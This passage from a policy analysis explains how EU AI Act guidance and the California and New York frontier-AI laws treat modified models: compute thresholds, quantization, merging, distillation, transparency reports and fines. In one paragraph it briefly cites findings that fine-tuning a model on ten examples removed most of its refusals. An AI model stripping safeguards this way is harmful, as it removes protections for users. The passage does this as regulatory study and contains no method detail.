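If the company doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models. A company that crosses the threshold by modifying a model with systemic risk takes on the duties for such models and must notify the Commission. The law firm Orrick notes in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) that the threshold applies only to other companies, because the original provider's changes never create a new model.

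Few modifications come close to the threshold. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of data, so a company that retrains every weight of a model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens would need about a trillion more to reach it. Li and Lee's Chinese-language training, which removed most of an assistant's advantage in English truthfulness, used a thousandth as many tokens. Training on ten examples, which removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, used far fewer, and rounding a model's weights to 4 bits needs no training.

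Merging and distillation are harder to classify. When a company estimates the total computation used to train a model with systemic risk, it must include the computation that produced all the weights it merged, even if the merge itself took minutes. For distillation, it can leave out the computation used to train the teacher, but must include the computation the teacher used to generate any training text that isn't public. The guidelines don't give an example of an outside company merging two models descended from the same base, so it's unclear how much of the computation used to pretrain that base would count as part of the modification.

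The threshold measures the compute used for a change, which is a poor guide to how much safety was lost, but it is only indicative. As the guidelines are worded, a change that used little compute but greatly increased systemic risk could still make a company the provider, since the Commission says that each case needs its own assessment. Its *General FAQ* leaves less room for this reading, because it says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they exceed the one-third threshold. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

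Someone who downloads a model and publishes a 4-bit copy will almost never become its provider, so the conditions in Appendix 2 won't apply to them. The original company still has to consider foreseeable changes by others when it assesses its own model. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by saying that an original provider can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk, which suggests that it expects providers to anticipate at least some smaller ones.

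Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when discussions aren't enough.

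### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Under the archived text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), this total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report covers basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

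The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Each of these large developers must explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. One developer could therefore count a 4-bit copy as substantially modified and another might not. Even when a report is due, the law doesn't require the developer to compare the two versions' refusals.

New York's RAISE Act will use almost the same wording from January 1, 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original act did not require a transparency report, and that lawmakers added one modeled on California's when they amended it. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also lets large developers decide when a model is substantially modified. Large developers that fail to publish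 a required report or don't follow their own framework face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

Both laws define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model. A company that quantizes or lightly fine-tunes another company's model doesn't meet that definition, no matter how much the change affects the model's safety. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says New York's definition also excludes companies that only host other developers' models or build applications on them.
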